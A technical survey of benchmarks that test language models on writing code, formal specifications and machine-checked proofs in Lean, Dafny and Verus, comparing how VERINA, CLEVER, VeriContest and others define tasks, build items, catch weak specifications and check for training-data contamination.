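# Benchmarks for verifiable programming: testing code, specification and proof generation separately and together

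## What a verified program consists of, and why one score is not enough

In verifiable programming, a program comes with a formal specification of what it must do and a machine-checked proof that it does it. Engineers have done this for decades under the name of formal verification, but mostly where a bug could do serious damage, because the work is slow. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, put the proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, at eleven person-years of expert effort. Large language models can write programs, specifications and proofs, and since 2023 researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well the models do so.

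Verified programs are harder to grade than ordinary code. A model generates code, a specification and a proof, each of which can be wrong in its own way, and the machine check covers only whether the code meets the specification.

### One small program in full

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its benchmark of 189 problems with a function called removeElement. The English description asks for a function that takes an array of integers and a position, counted from zero, and returns the array without the element at that position, keeping the others in their original order.

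The code is a single line of Lean, a language for both programming and writing proofs. It calls a library function that removes the element at index k from the array s.

The specification has two halves. The precondition states what the inputs must satisfy: here, k must be smaller than the size of s. The postcondition states how the output must relate to the inputs, and here it has three parts:

- the result has one element fewer than s;
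- at every position i before k, result[i] = s[i];
- at every position i from k to the end of the result, result[i] = s[i + 1].

These lines describe the right answer but not how to compute it. A theorem then states that for every array s and every k that meets the precondition, the output of removeElement meets the postcondition. The proof is an argument for that theorem, written so that a machine can check each step. VERINA doesn't need stored proofs to grade a model, since Lean can check whatever proof the model writes. Ye and colleagues still wrote proofs for 46 of the 189 problems to check the benchmark itself.

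Each item also has positive tests, which are input-output pairs that a correct specification must accept, and negative tests, which are pairs it must reject. All the tests for removeElement use the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

| k | Output | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | positive | meets every condition |
| 5 | (none) | negative | k is not smaller than the array size |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | negative | the result is too short |
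| 2 | 2, 2, 4, 5 | negative | an element before position 2 has changed |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | negative | the last element is wrong |

Tests are useful even when there is a proof, because they can reveal a specification that doesn't match the English description. The theorem relates only the code to the specification, and no theorem can relate the specification to the description, because English has no formal meaning to reason from. If the person writing the specification had forgotten the third part of the postcondition, the proof would still go through, with less to prove, and only the last of the tests above would expose the gap.

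### What a verifier does

A verifier is the program that checks the proof, which covers every permitted input, whereas a test runs the code on only one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems. The measured success of almost every model fell, by up to 19.3% for single attempts, because the earlier tests had let wrong programs through.

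Whoever writes a proof in Lean has to spell out each step, though a single command can often handle a routine one, and Lean checks them all. *miniCodeProps* (Lohn and Welleck, 2024) gives a short example. A function inserts a number into a list, in front of the first element larger than it, and the claim is that the list grows by exactly one. The proof is by induction. For the empty list, the claim follows from the definition. For a longer list, there are two cases. If the new number is smaller than the head of the list, it goes in front and the length rises by one. Otherwise, the function moves on to the rest of the list, where the claim holds by the induction hypothesis.

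In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes code with preconditions and postconditions. Dafny turns the claim of correctness into logical formulas, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove them. The solver usually cannot reason about loops unaided, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a function that finds the largest element of an array. Its invariant is essentially that the current candidate is the largest element checked so far. Once the loop has checked the whole array, this is the same claim as the postcondition.

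Assertions, like invariants, are hints. Each states an intermediate fact for the solver to use, and some of these facts seem too obvious to a human to need stating. For example, *DafnyPro* (2026) includes a method that decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The version that verifies has an assertion after the loop that the whole array equals the slice from its start to its full length.

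Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a mainstream systems language. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) shows a binary search whose invariants state that every element to the left of the search window is smaller than the target and every element to its right is at least as large. Another line specifies the width of the window as a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which proves that the loop ends.

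"Writing the proof" means different work in different systems. In Dafny it can take no work at all. In *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024), 26.9% of the programs verified with every hint removed and no model involved. But, as Ye and colleagues point out, the solver is a black box, and when it fails the reason can be hard to find. Lean shows the remaining goal after each step, which a model can use to repair its proof.

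In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 77 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean to measure how much the choice of system matters. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Part of the gap may come from keeping the specifications identical, which Zhao and colleagues concede made some of them unnatural in Lean. Even so, a percentage means very little if the verifier is not named.

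### How to read pass@k

Most of these benchmarks report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The usual way of computing it comes from the paper that introduced HumanEval, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Simply drawing k answers per problem gives a noisy figure, so the evaluator draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

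pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If a model gives five answers to a problem and two are right, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.4 and its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

The formula specifies how to count successes but not what counts as one. Code usually succeeds if it passes the tests, and a proof succeeds if the verifier accepts it. Not every evaluation that allows k attempts fits the definition, either. Loughridge and colleagues gave each model up to ten tries and showed it Dafny's error message after each failure, so later tries built on earlier ones.

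### What a "verified" percentage leaves open

If a benchmark asks for code, specification and proof together and reports only that a model produced verified programs for 58% of the problems, readers can't tell what went wrong in the other 42%. Misu and colleagues, who ran an experiment of this kind, give three possible explanations for a method that has a postcondition and still fails: the postcondition is wrong, the code is wrong, or both are right and Dafny could not find the proof. Syntax errors are another cause. With their plainest prompt, 51 of GPT-4's 73 failed methods contained syntax errors, so the solver never checked their logic. Someone trying to improve the model would do something different in each case, so they need to know more than the overall percentage.

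The 58% is just as hard to interpret. Misu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 178 simple programming problems, with three kinds of prompt and five attempts at each. They then read every verified method by hand and called its postcondition strong if it captured the task.

| Prompt | Verified | Verified, with any postcondition | Verified, with a strong postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 (58%) | 56 | 34 (19%) |
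| Description, function signature and three tests | 95 (53%) | 30 | 18 (10%) |
| Description with similar problems worked step by step | 114 (64%) | 114 | 103 (58%) |

The elaborate third prompt gains only six percentage points over the plain one in the "verified" column, but it triples the number of useful results, shown in the last column. With the plain prompt, 48 of the 104 verified methods had no postcondition, so Dafny had no statement of the task to check them against. Others had a weak postcondition. For example, when asked to interleave three sequences, a model wrote a postcondition that fixed only the length of the result, so any sequence of that length would satisfy it.

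The same thing could happen to removeElement. If its postcondition had only the first part, a program that drops the last element whatever k is would satisfy the specification, and the proof would be valid. A later section covers such vacuous successes and how to catch them.

A specification can also be detailed and wrong. If a model wrongly assumes that positions are numbered from one, it might write code that removes the wrong element, a specification that requires removing that element, and a correct proof that the code meets the specification. Sun and colleagues deliberately built similar errors. For each of 60 textbook programs, they made four faulty variants by changing the description, the specification or the code, while ensuring that the code still met the specification. Dafny correctly accepted all 240, because it checks only whether the code meets the specification. A verifier's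 result therefore cannot serve as the only score when the model writes its own specification.

Misu and colleagues read every postcondition by hand, which works for 178 small methods but does not scale much further. Later benchmarks needed ways to judge code, specification and proof separately, and mostly by machine.

### From code tests to separate scores

The first widely used benchmarks tested code generation alone, with no specifications or proofs. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, and MBPP has about a thousand crowd-sourced ones with three tests each.

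Two benchmarks from 2024 test proof generation separately. DafnyBench removes the invariants and assertions from 782 verified Dafny programs, and the model must add back enough hints for each program to verify, without changing the preconditions or postconditions. The best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, scored 67.8%, but 26.9% of the programs verified without a model's help. *miniCodeProps* provides 201 statements about small Lean programs, and the model only has to prove them. Lohn and Welleck found that the methods available then could prove some of the easy statements and almost none of the others. Scores on both benchmarks are easy to interpret because every failure is a failure to prove. But neither benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program should do, which Loughridge and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of DafnyBench.

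Two other projects already covered all three artefacts: Clover in 2023, and the experiment by Misu and colleagues, usually cited as Dafny-Synthesis. Their weakness, according to Ye and colleagues, is that they fold specification and proof into one task. One of Clover's experiments shows what this means. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of their 60 programs and asked for preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants together. It succeeded on 28 at the first try and on 41 with three tries and feedback from Dafny. A miss could mean a misunderstood program or merely a missing invariant, and the total does not separate them. (The criticism is not unanimous: Xie and colleagues class Clover among the benchmarks that do support combining separate tasks.)

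VERINA and CLEVER, both from May 2025, score each stage separately. In VERINA's first results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems, specifications that accept exactly the correct programs for 51.0%, and valid proofs for 3.6%, with one attempt each. A single overall score would have made the model look almost incapable and hidden that it was failing at the proof stage.

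*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test on 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification written for the benchmark, and then prove that its code meets the reference. No system completed both stages on more than one problem, although Claude 3.7, using a proof-search agent called COPRA, completed the code stage on 14 problems and the specification stage on two. Problems with manageable specifications tended to have difficult code proofs, and vice versa, so the end-to-end score was lower than the score for either stage.

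The vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, has more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. VeriContest followed in May 2026 with 1,006 competition problems in Rust. The best model tested on VeriContest, GPT-5.5, scored 97.51% on code from a description, 57.16% on specifications, 13.82% on proofs and 6.76% on all three together. Xie and colleagues concluded that specifications and proofs were the bottlenecks.

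For proofs, that conclusion held for about five months. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean, covering 1,007 problems by their count. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 of the resulting theorems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. This result is only loosely comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.82%, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, while the agents worked in Lean and could revise their proofs in response to error messages. The agents were also given the benchmark's specifications, so the run didn't test specification writing and doesn't change the 57.16% figure.

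## Define each task by what the model is given and what it returns

A full benchmark item has four parts: an English description, a program, a specification and a proof. To make a task, an evaluator shows the model some of these parts and asks it to write others. For removeElement, asking for only the proof tests proving, while giving only the description tests whether the model can write the program, specification and proof together. Ye and colleagues define six tasks for VERINA in this way.

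| Task | The model gets | The model returns | Working situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | description | code | A programmer asks an assistant for a function |
| Specification generation | description | specification | A team wants its requirements in formal terms, with or without code to follow |
| Proof generation | code, specification | proof | Code and specification exist, but nobody has shown that they agree |
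| Specification-guided code generation | description, specification | code, proof | An expert states what the program must do and leaves the programming to the model |
| Specification inference from code | description, code | specification, proof | A developer has working code and wants a formal contract for it |
| End-to-end verifiable generation | description | code, specification, proof | A user has only a request in English |

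Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) focus on the fourth situation in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They imagine a future in which people write only specifications, and they coined "vericoding" for this task to contrast it with "vibe coding", where the model works from English and nobody proves the code correct.

Two evaluations can use the same task name but give the model different inputs, so a reader comparing scores needs to know what each model was given. VERINA's proof generation task includes the English description along with the code and specification, whereas Xie and colleagues define the task in VeriContest by the code and specification alone. When Serbanuta and colleagues solved VeriContest's proof tasks, they gave their agents the description as well.

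### Keeping the stages apart

Every VERINA task includes a function signature, which sets the function's name and the types of its inputs and output. For example, removeElement takes an array of integers and a natural number and returns an array of integers. Without the signature, a model might reasonably return both the shortened array and the removed element. The tests would then not run on its code, and the reference specification would not apply to it.

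For more complicated programs, a task must give the model more than a signature. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Where a Java problem involves helper classes, the benchmark also fixes each class's fields so that a model cannot invent its own representation of the data.

Bursuc and colleagues count the signature as part of the specification. By that definition, VERINA's specification task gives the model a small part of the answer, but automatic scoring would be very hard without the signature.

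Proof generation needs a further safeguard in Dafny and Verus. These languages interleave code and proof in one block, whereas Lean puts the code in a definition and the proof in a separate theorem. A model that adds invariants to a Dafny or Verus program could therefore also change the program. Xie and colleagues reject any output that alters the code or the specification. For the vericoding tasks, where the model writes both code and proof, Bursuc and colleagues mark the blanks with tags, collect only the model's text for each blank and insert it into the original file.

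An evaluator can include or omit an optional input without changing the rest of the task. In VERINA, the reference specification is an optional input to code generation, and the reference code is an optional input to specification generation. The difference between the scores with and without the optional input shows how much it helps. The reference code didn't help o4-mini generate specifications, since the model got 51.0% right without it and 50.6% with it.

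Xie and colleagues tested code generation with three sets of inputs. GPT-5.5 scored 97.51% from the description, 77.44% from the specification and 84.49% from both. Any of these figures could have appeared as the model's "code generation" score in a benchmark that used only one of the settings. Adding the specification to the description lowered GPT-5.5's score here, but in VERINA it consistently raised the scores.

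Adding an optional input to a single task doesn't make it a combined task. A model that reads code and writes a specification has done only half of specification inference, which also requires a proof that the code meets the specification. Likewise, when Xie and colleagues supply a specification and ask for code, they score the code with tests and don't ask for a proof.

The last choice is whether a later stage uses the model's own earlier work or the benchmark's reference version. A model that proves its own code against its own specification can make the same mistake in both, such as counting positions from one, and still produce a valid proof. If it gets the reference code and specification instead, its earlier mistakes cannot affect the result, so any failure is in the proof. An evaluator can then substitute the model's own work and measure how far the score falls. Ye and colleagues did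 this with the optional inputs to code and specification generation, and scores generally fell.

By contrast, Qian and colleagues' main setting has the model rely on its own specification throughout, and they substitute the reference specification only to diagnose failures. They object to treating good scores on separate stages as evidence of end-to-end ability, because a generated specification changes the work that follows. If a model gave removeElement the precondition that k must be zero, its code would have to handle only the first element and the proof would be easier. A more complete specification usually leaves more to prove. The end-to-end task is therefore worth running as well as the separate ones, because this interaction can't be calculated from the separate scores.

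Combined tasks also differ in the order of work. In VERINA's end-to-end task, the model writes the code and the specification independently. In CLEVER, it writes the specification first and is given it again when writing the code. Bursuc and colleagues point out that both benchmarks have the model finish its code before it starts the proof. In their own experiments, a model could go back and change the code to make the proof easier.

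### "Modular" and "compositional"

Ye and colleagues call VERINA modular because an evaluator can test each stage alone, and compositional because the stages also combine into larger tasks. A benchmark can cover code, specification and proof without having either property. For example, if a model must write all three at once and gets a single mark, an evaluator can't test the proof stage alone. Composition doesn't apply to a benchmark with a single task, such as DafnyBench, and both Ye and colleagues and Xie and colleagues leave that entry blank in their comparison tables.

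*Re:Form* (2025) uses "compositional" differently from VERINA. It introduces DafnyComp, a set of synthetic Dafny programs for measuring "compositional reasoning", which means reasoning about several functions that work together. The word describes the programs in DafnyComp but the tasks in VERINA. A benchmark of single functions can therefore be compositional in VERINA's sense, but a benchmark of large programs with one fixed task can be compositional only in DafnyComp's sense.

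### Which benchmarks cover which tasks

In the table below, "yes" means that the benchmark's design includes the task with roughly the inputs and outputs given above.

| Benchmark | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification-guided code | Specification from code | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CLEVER | no | yes | no | yes | no | disputed |
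| VeriContest | yes | yes | yes | tests only, no proof | no | yes |
| Vericoding | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AlgoVeri | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| DafnyBench | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| VeriBench | no | no | no | no | no | from a Python program |

VERINA's design allows the most tasks. Its main results cover the three single tasks and the end-to-end task. Ye and colleagues also describe specification inference from code, but they don't report a combined score for it in those results. No other benchmark in the table includes that task, which leaves it the least tested of the six. FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs, comes close, but the model infers the specification without proving anything.

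The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri set the same kind of task but treat the description differently. In vericoding it is optional, and Bursuc and colleagues found that adding it made no significant difference. In AlgoVeri it names the algorithm the code must implement. Bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same sorting specification, so Zhao and colleagues use a language model to check that verified code implements the named algorithm.

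In VeriBench, the model gets a Python program with its documentation and has to produce a verified Lean version, a task that doesn't fit any of the six rows. *POLCA* (2026) reproduces one item, a function that squares a natural number. The Python file already contains the code, several tests and a function that checks the precondition. The model has much less to work out than it would from a description alone, but it still has to write the Lean code, the formal statement and the proof. Xie and colleagues list VeriBench among the end-to-end benchmarks but note the different input.

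Some papers classify benchmarks inconsistently. Bursuc and colleagues define verification as proving that given code meets a given specification. Their table lists VeriBench and *VerifyThisBench* (2025) under verification, but their text says that models write both the code and the specifications in these benchmarks. Xie and colleagues give the vericoding benchmark at least partial credit for specification generation in their table, but their text correctly describes it as combining code and proof.

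### The dispute over CLEVER

Papers disagree most about how to classify CLEVER. Thakur and colleagues call it a benchmark for end-to-end verified code generation because the model starts from English and solves a problem only if Lean accepts both proofs, one for its specification and one for its code. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also treats CLEVER as end-to-end, but considers only what the model has to write. It puts CLEVER and VERINA in one category, in which the model produces specification, code and proof from a description.

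Ye and colleagues credit CLEVER with two of the six tasks, specification generation and specification-guided code generation. They count a task only if an evaluator can run it with its own inputs and outputs, and by that definition CLEVER does lack three of the tasks they say it lacks. It has no score for code without a proof, although Thakur and colleagues run HumanEval's example tests on the code and keep the result out of the main score. It also has no task in which the model gets finished code and only has to prove it correct, and no task that starts from code.

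Their denial that CLEVER has an end-to-end task is harder to defend. They don't argue for it separately, and presumably they see CLEVER's two stages as two tasks, the second of which relies on the reference specification. But VERINA's end-to-end task relies on it too, since the model must prove its code against the reference. Both benchmarks require a correct specification, correct code and a valid proof for the same problem, so a definition of "end-to-end" that includes VERINA should include CLEVER as well. They differ mainly in how they judge the specification, since CLEVER requires a proof of equivalence, while VERINA uses tests when no proof is available. CLEVER also doesn't fit neatly into the specification-guided cell, because the model writes its code from the description and its own specification, and the reference is used only for the proof.

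Xie and colleagues take a position in between. They credit CLEVER with all three basic tasks, because the model writes a specification, code and proofs at some point, but they don't class it as compositional. They don't state their criterion for "compositional", but the classification makes sense if the term means that an evaluator can run each basic task alone and recombine them, since CLEVER's code stage always ends in a proof.

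Qian and colleagues have the strictest definition, which neither CLEVER nor VERINA meets. They require "self-spec" generation, in which the model uses its own specification throughout writing, repairing and verifying the code. They require this because a user who has only a request in English has no reference specification with which to correct the model's reading of it.

Ye and colleagues used the reference to stop a model from writing code and a specification that say the same thing in different words, which would make the proof trivial. Thakur and colleagues used it to judge the code independently of whether the model had got the specification right. VeriContest is missing from the comparison by Qian and colleagues but seems to meet their definition. Verus checks the program against the model's own specification, and a separate check compares that specification with the reference.

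Readers can also infer little about a score from the benchmark's label, because researchers often reuse the problems for a different task. Bursuc and colleagues took problems from VERINA and CLEVER, deleted the code and proofs, and kept the specifications as input. Li and colleagues class VERINA as a benchmark for code, specifications and proofs, but in their own experiments the model gets the specification and writes only the code and proof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, cites a score of 54.0% for Goedel-Code-Prover on CLEVER's problems. That system only had to prove the correctness of programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked.

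## Write items that keep the stages apart

A benchmark item usually serves several tasks, so a fault in one part can distort the score for another. A model given a vague English description can write a reasonable specification and still be marked wrong. If the reference specification contains the algorithm, a model can copy it and get credit for programming. Authors have to check both whether each part is correct and what it reveals about the others.

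Ye and colleagues built VERINA's 189 items largely by hand. Xie and colleagues wrote 91 of VeriContest's 1,006 items by hand, then had a coding agent draft the rest under human review.

### Descriptions and reference code

Ye and colleagues took their problems from three sources. They translated 49 into Lean by hand from Misu and colleagues' Dafny versions of MBPP problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate another 59 from Clover's Dafny programs, then corrected the results. Students on a theorem-proving course chose the remaining 81 from sites such as LeetCode and formalised them as a lab assignment. Models generally did worse on the students' problems.

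The MBPP descriptions were often too short to formalise, so Ye and colleagues rewrote them to state the intent, the type of each input and the expected output. If a description leaves a case unclear, the programmer and the specification writer may choose different behaviours, even though both have read it correctly. For example, a description of removeElement that didn't specify where counting starts would have two correct formalisations. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* identifies 13 CLEVER problems whose descriptions allow a valid reading that differs from the reference. Such differences most often concern inputs at the edge of what is permitted.

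Reference code shows that the problem has a solution and supplies the expected outputs for the tests. Xie and colleagues submitted each of their programs to the online judge of LeetCode or Codeforces, the two competition sites that supplied their problems. The judge runs hidden tests and enforces time and memory limits.

Some problems are easy to program but unsuitable for a proof task. One CLEVER problem asks for the nth Fibonacci number that is prime. A program can search for it, but when CLEVER appeared nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody could prove that the search always ends.

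### When the specification gives away the program

Specification leakage occurs when a specification reveals the implementation, so that a model can copy it. Thakur and colleagues illustrate it with a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Their leaking specification requires the result to be 0 if n is 0, 1 if n is 1, and otherwise the sum of the program's own outputs for the two previous positions. A model can copy these cases into Lean as a recursive function, then prove it correct by unfolding, which means replacing each name with its definition, until the code and specification match. The model gets credit for the code and proof without having reasoned about either.

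To prevent this, Thakur and colleagues wrote what they call non-computable specifications, which state logical conditions instead of giving something to run. For Fibonacci they define a relation F(n, f), meaning "f is the nth Fibonacci number", by three rules:

- F(0, 0) holds;
- F(1, 1) holds;
- if F(n, a) and F(n + 1, b) hold, then F(n + 2, a + b) holds.

The specification requires F(n, result). Unfolding alone no longer proves the program correct, because the model has to show by induction that the program's outputs satisfy the rules.

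Their second example asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most w. In the leaking version, the result is true exactly when both conditions hold. GPT-4o copied the two conditions as its program, and a few steps of unfolding and simplification completed the proof. The non-computable version has four implications:

- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome;
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w;
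- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false;
- if the sum is more than w, the result is false.

This time GPT-4o wrote its own test, comparing the list with its reverse, and its proof failed. A valid proof would have had to connect that test with the library's definition of a palindrome.

But the last two implications in the new version only restate the first two, so a program that always returns false satisfies all four. The rewrite hid the program but also dropped the requirement that the result be true when both conditions hold.

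In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) consider the Fibonacci remedy incomplete too, because a model can easily turn the rules back into a recursive function. They also found that leakage is common in VERINA, although Ye and colleagues say they wrote every reference specification so that it could not serve directly as code. One VERINA problem is to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. Its specification contains a complete expression that computes this count, and requires that the result minus the count and the count minus the result both equal zero. Both conditions are needed to force equality because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. In one experiment, a model returned the counting expression as its program.

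This example weakens one of VERINA's findings. Models wrote better code when they had the reference specification, and Ye and colleagues attributed the whole gain to semantic understanding, arguing that the specifications could not be used as code. Some of the gain may have come from copying the specification.

Gloeckle and colleagues kept the specifications unchanged and restricted the answers. They required imperative code, which uses loops and mutable variables, and had a language model reject programs that merely wrapped a functional expression like the one above. GPT-5's success rate on VERINA fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. Not all of the drop is due to leakage from the specifications, because the rule also excludes functional solutions that a model worked out for itself or found in Lean's library.

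Requiring a specification to be "non-computable" is stricter than necessary. A specification can be run to check a proposed answer without showing how to find one. For example, a sorting specification might require the output to contain the same elements as the input, in increasing order. A computer can easily check a list against that, but the specification contains no sorting method. A model could still write a program that tries every ordering until one passes, but a time limit will catch most such programs. Xie and colleagues allow one second per test. When they supplied both the description and the specification, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,006 programs and 24 of GPT-5.5's ran out of time. They attribute this to models translating "for all" and "there exists" directly into code instead of finding an efficient algorithm.

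Some functions can only be defined by their procedure. The MD5 checksum, for example, is a short code calculated from a file by a fixed series of steps, and a specification can only repeat those steps. Thakur and colleagues left the HumanEval problem on MD5 out of CLEVER, partly because they could find no popular hashing library in Lean. They describe how to convert a computable definition into rules like those for F, but a model could recover the steps from such rules, as it can for Fibonacci. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write Lean specifications, allows the form "result = f(input)" only where the problem prescribes the output, an exception that covers MD5. A benchmark author could keep such a problem to test code generation from the description, but a proof score on it would mean little.

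An author can also avoid leakage by specifying too little. FVAPPS, a set of 4,715 Lean problems with automatically generated specifications, has an item about the minimum cost of winning an election. The item's theorems require only that the cost is not negative, stays below a certain bound and is zero in a few simple cases. Thakur and colleagues show that a program that always returns zero satisfies all of them.

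### Tests that a weak specification fails

Positive tests should run every line of the reference program. Lean has no robust tool for measuring line coverage, so Ye and colleagues measured it on Python versions of their programs. They then confirmed by hand that the same tests run every line of the Lean code.

They altered each positive test to make at least three negative ones, except for functions that return true or false, which have only one wrong answer for each input. They also labelled each negative test by whether it violates the precondition or the postcondition, so that an evaluator can grade the two conditions separately.

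LeetCode and Codeforces keep their tests private, so Xie and colleagues had to generate their own. For each problem, a model wrote a program that produces inputs, along with a Verus proof that every input meets the precondition. The reference program then supplied the outputs. The resulting positive tests cover 99.60% of the reference code's lines. Each negative test pairs a valid input with a wrong output, which comes from one of three kinds of mutation:

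- a language model writes five subtly broken versions of the reference program, and the researchers keep those that pass some of the positive tests but not all;
- a tool called cargo-mutants makes small mechanical changes to the code, such as swapping an operator;
- a script changes the correct output directly, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a list.

This method treats any output that differs from the reference as wrong, which is safe only if the problem has a single right answer. VeriContest Lite, a 300-problem subset, excludes any problem that needs a custom program to judge outputs.

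Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe to run these tests on a specification. It translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. For instance, a condition on every position in an array can become a loop over the array. If the translated postcondition accepts a negative test, the postcondition is too weak.

LeetCode 34 shows how a weak postcondition can go unnoticed. Given a sorted array and a target number, the program must return the target's first and last positions, or −1 twice if the target is absent. For the array [2, 4, 4, 7] and the target 4, the right answer is [1, 2], but the original postcondition also accepted outputs such as [−9, −8].

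| Requirement | Why −9, −8 passes |
|---|---|
| The result has two entries | It has two |
| If the target is absent, both entries are −1 | The target is present |
| If the first entry is −1, the target is absent | The first entry is not −1 |
| If the first entry is zero or more, it is the target's first position and no greater than the second entry | The first entry is negative |
| If the second entry is zero or more, it is the target's last position | The second entry is negative |
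| Either both entries are −1 or neither is | Neither is |

The conditions cover −1 and numbers from zero up, but do not exclude other negative numbers. Xie and colleagues added a requirement that each entry be either −1 or at least zero. Neither the online judge nor Verus could have revealed the problem, because the reference program was correct and satisfied both the weak postcondition and the repaired one.

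Post2Exe converted 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, or 85%, and found 60 that were too weak, although human reviewers had already passed them. The 152 it could not convert use features that the tool cannot translate, such as a condition on every integer, which no loop could finish checking. Two reviewers read each of these, and the team found another 13 weak postconditions. The tool helps least on problems that LeetCode rates "hard", where it could not convert 18.0% of the postconditions, compared with 5.3% for "easy" problems.

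One error that reviewers corrected resembles the fault in CLEVER's palindrome example. In LeetCode 1276, a program must find how many burgers of two kinds will use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if it can't be done. The original specification required that a solution exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but not the reverse. A program could therefore satisfy it by always returning an empty list. The reviewers fixed this by changing "if" to "if and only if".

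Instead of using a separate translator, *AuXSpec* pairs each Lean specification with an executable checker and a lemma stating that the two are equivalent. Tests can then run on the checker while proofs use the logical version. Lean guarantees that the two agree, but each item needs an extra proof.

### What a reference proof adds

A reference proof shows that the proof task is possible, but VERINA has one for only 46 of its 189 items. Gloeckle and colleagues later let their agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and the agents succeeded for 12 items. Trying to write a reference proof for any of those 12 would have failed and might have exposed the fault.

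Every VeriContest item has a reference proof that its code, which the online judge has accepted, meets the specification. Xie and colleagues argue that this proof shows the specification doesn't exclude correct solutions. That holds if each input has only one correct output, since all correct programs then give the same results. If an input has several correct outputs, the specification might accept the reference program's output and reject the others.

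Benchmark authors can also look for disproofs of their specifications while writing them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, used AI agents for this. An agent could submit a machine-checked proof that the reference code fails its specifications, that no program can satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Such errors can survive compilation and human review. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications. It recommends checking specifications with both random tests and an AI reviewer as they are written.

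### Building by hand and building with an agent

| | VERINA | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 189 | 1,006 |
| Median lines of reference code | 9 | 33 |
| Median positive tests | 5 | 268.5 |
| Median negative tests | 12 | 2,610 |
| Items with a reference proof | 46 | 1,006 |
| Human review | at least two authors | at least two experts |

Manual work is slow even for small programs. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each CLEVER specification and 15 minutes reviewing it, and some took more than an hour. In VeriContest's second phase, an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex had 20 minutes to produce a specification, code and a proof, guided by examples from the 91 manual items. If it failed, an expert had up to another 20 minutes to give it feedback or finish the proof by hand. Expert review then took about seven minutes per problem.

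Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, about 13% of the benchmark, but found only 45 of them in the second phase's quick human reviews. They found most of the rest through Post2Exe and a closer reading of the postconditions it couldn't convert. A team that copies the agent-based method without the tests should therefore expect many weak specifications to remain. VERINA's 12 impossible specifications suggest that careful manual work isn't enough either.

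VeriContest, the larger benchmark, measures more finely than VERINA, since one problem changes a score by about a tenth of a percentage point rather than half a point. But its problems were heavily selected. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because they needed features or data structures that Verus did not support. They attempted the remaining 1,360 and dropped 354 that neither the agent nor the expert could finish in time. Nearly half of those 354 required a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best possible answer. Problems rated "easy" made up 26% of the LeetCode pool before screening but half of the LeetCode problems in the benchmark.

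VeriContest contains only proofs that an agent, sometimes with expert help, could complete within 40 minutes in early 2026. GPT-5.5's score of 13.82% on the proof task therefore doesn't measure its performance on competition problems in general.

### Exposure to training data

Both benchmarks use well-known problems, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, Ye and colleagues compared VERINA's Lean solutions with The Stack, a public collection of about 550 million code files from GitHub. They found no shared 10-grams (runs of ten consecutive tokens) and concluded that there was "no risk of direct contamination".

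That conclusion is too strong. The Stack is not the training set of the commercial models that Ye and colleagues tested, and the developers of those models don't publish their training data. A search for exact runs of tokens also can't detect the same algorithm written in another language, and LeetCode solutions are widely available in Python and Java. The test covered only the solutions, although 108 of the problems have published Dafny versions whose specifications express much the same conditions. Ye and colleagues do acknowledge that the familiar topics pose a risk.

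Xie and colleagues ran a similar test against the 2.7 million Rust files in The Stack, but reported the degree of overlap.

| Part of the item | Average share of 10-grams found in The Stack |
|---|---|
| Reference code | 28.1% |
| Specification | 6.1% |
| Proof | 0.7% |

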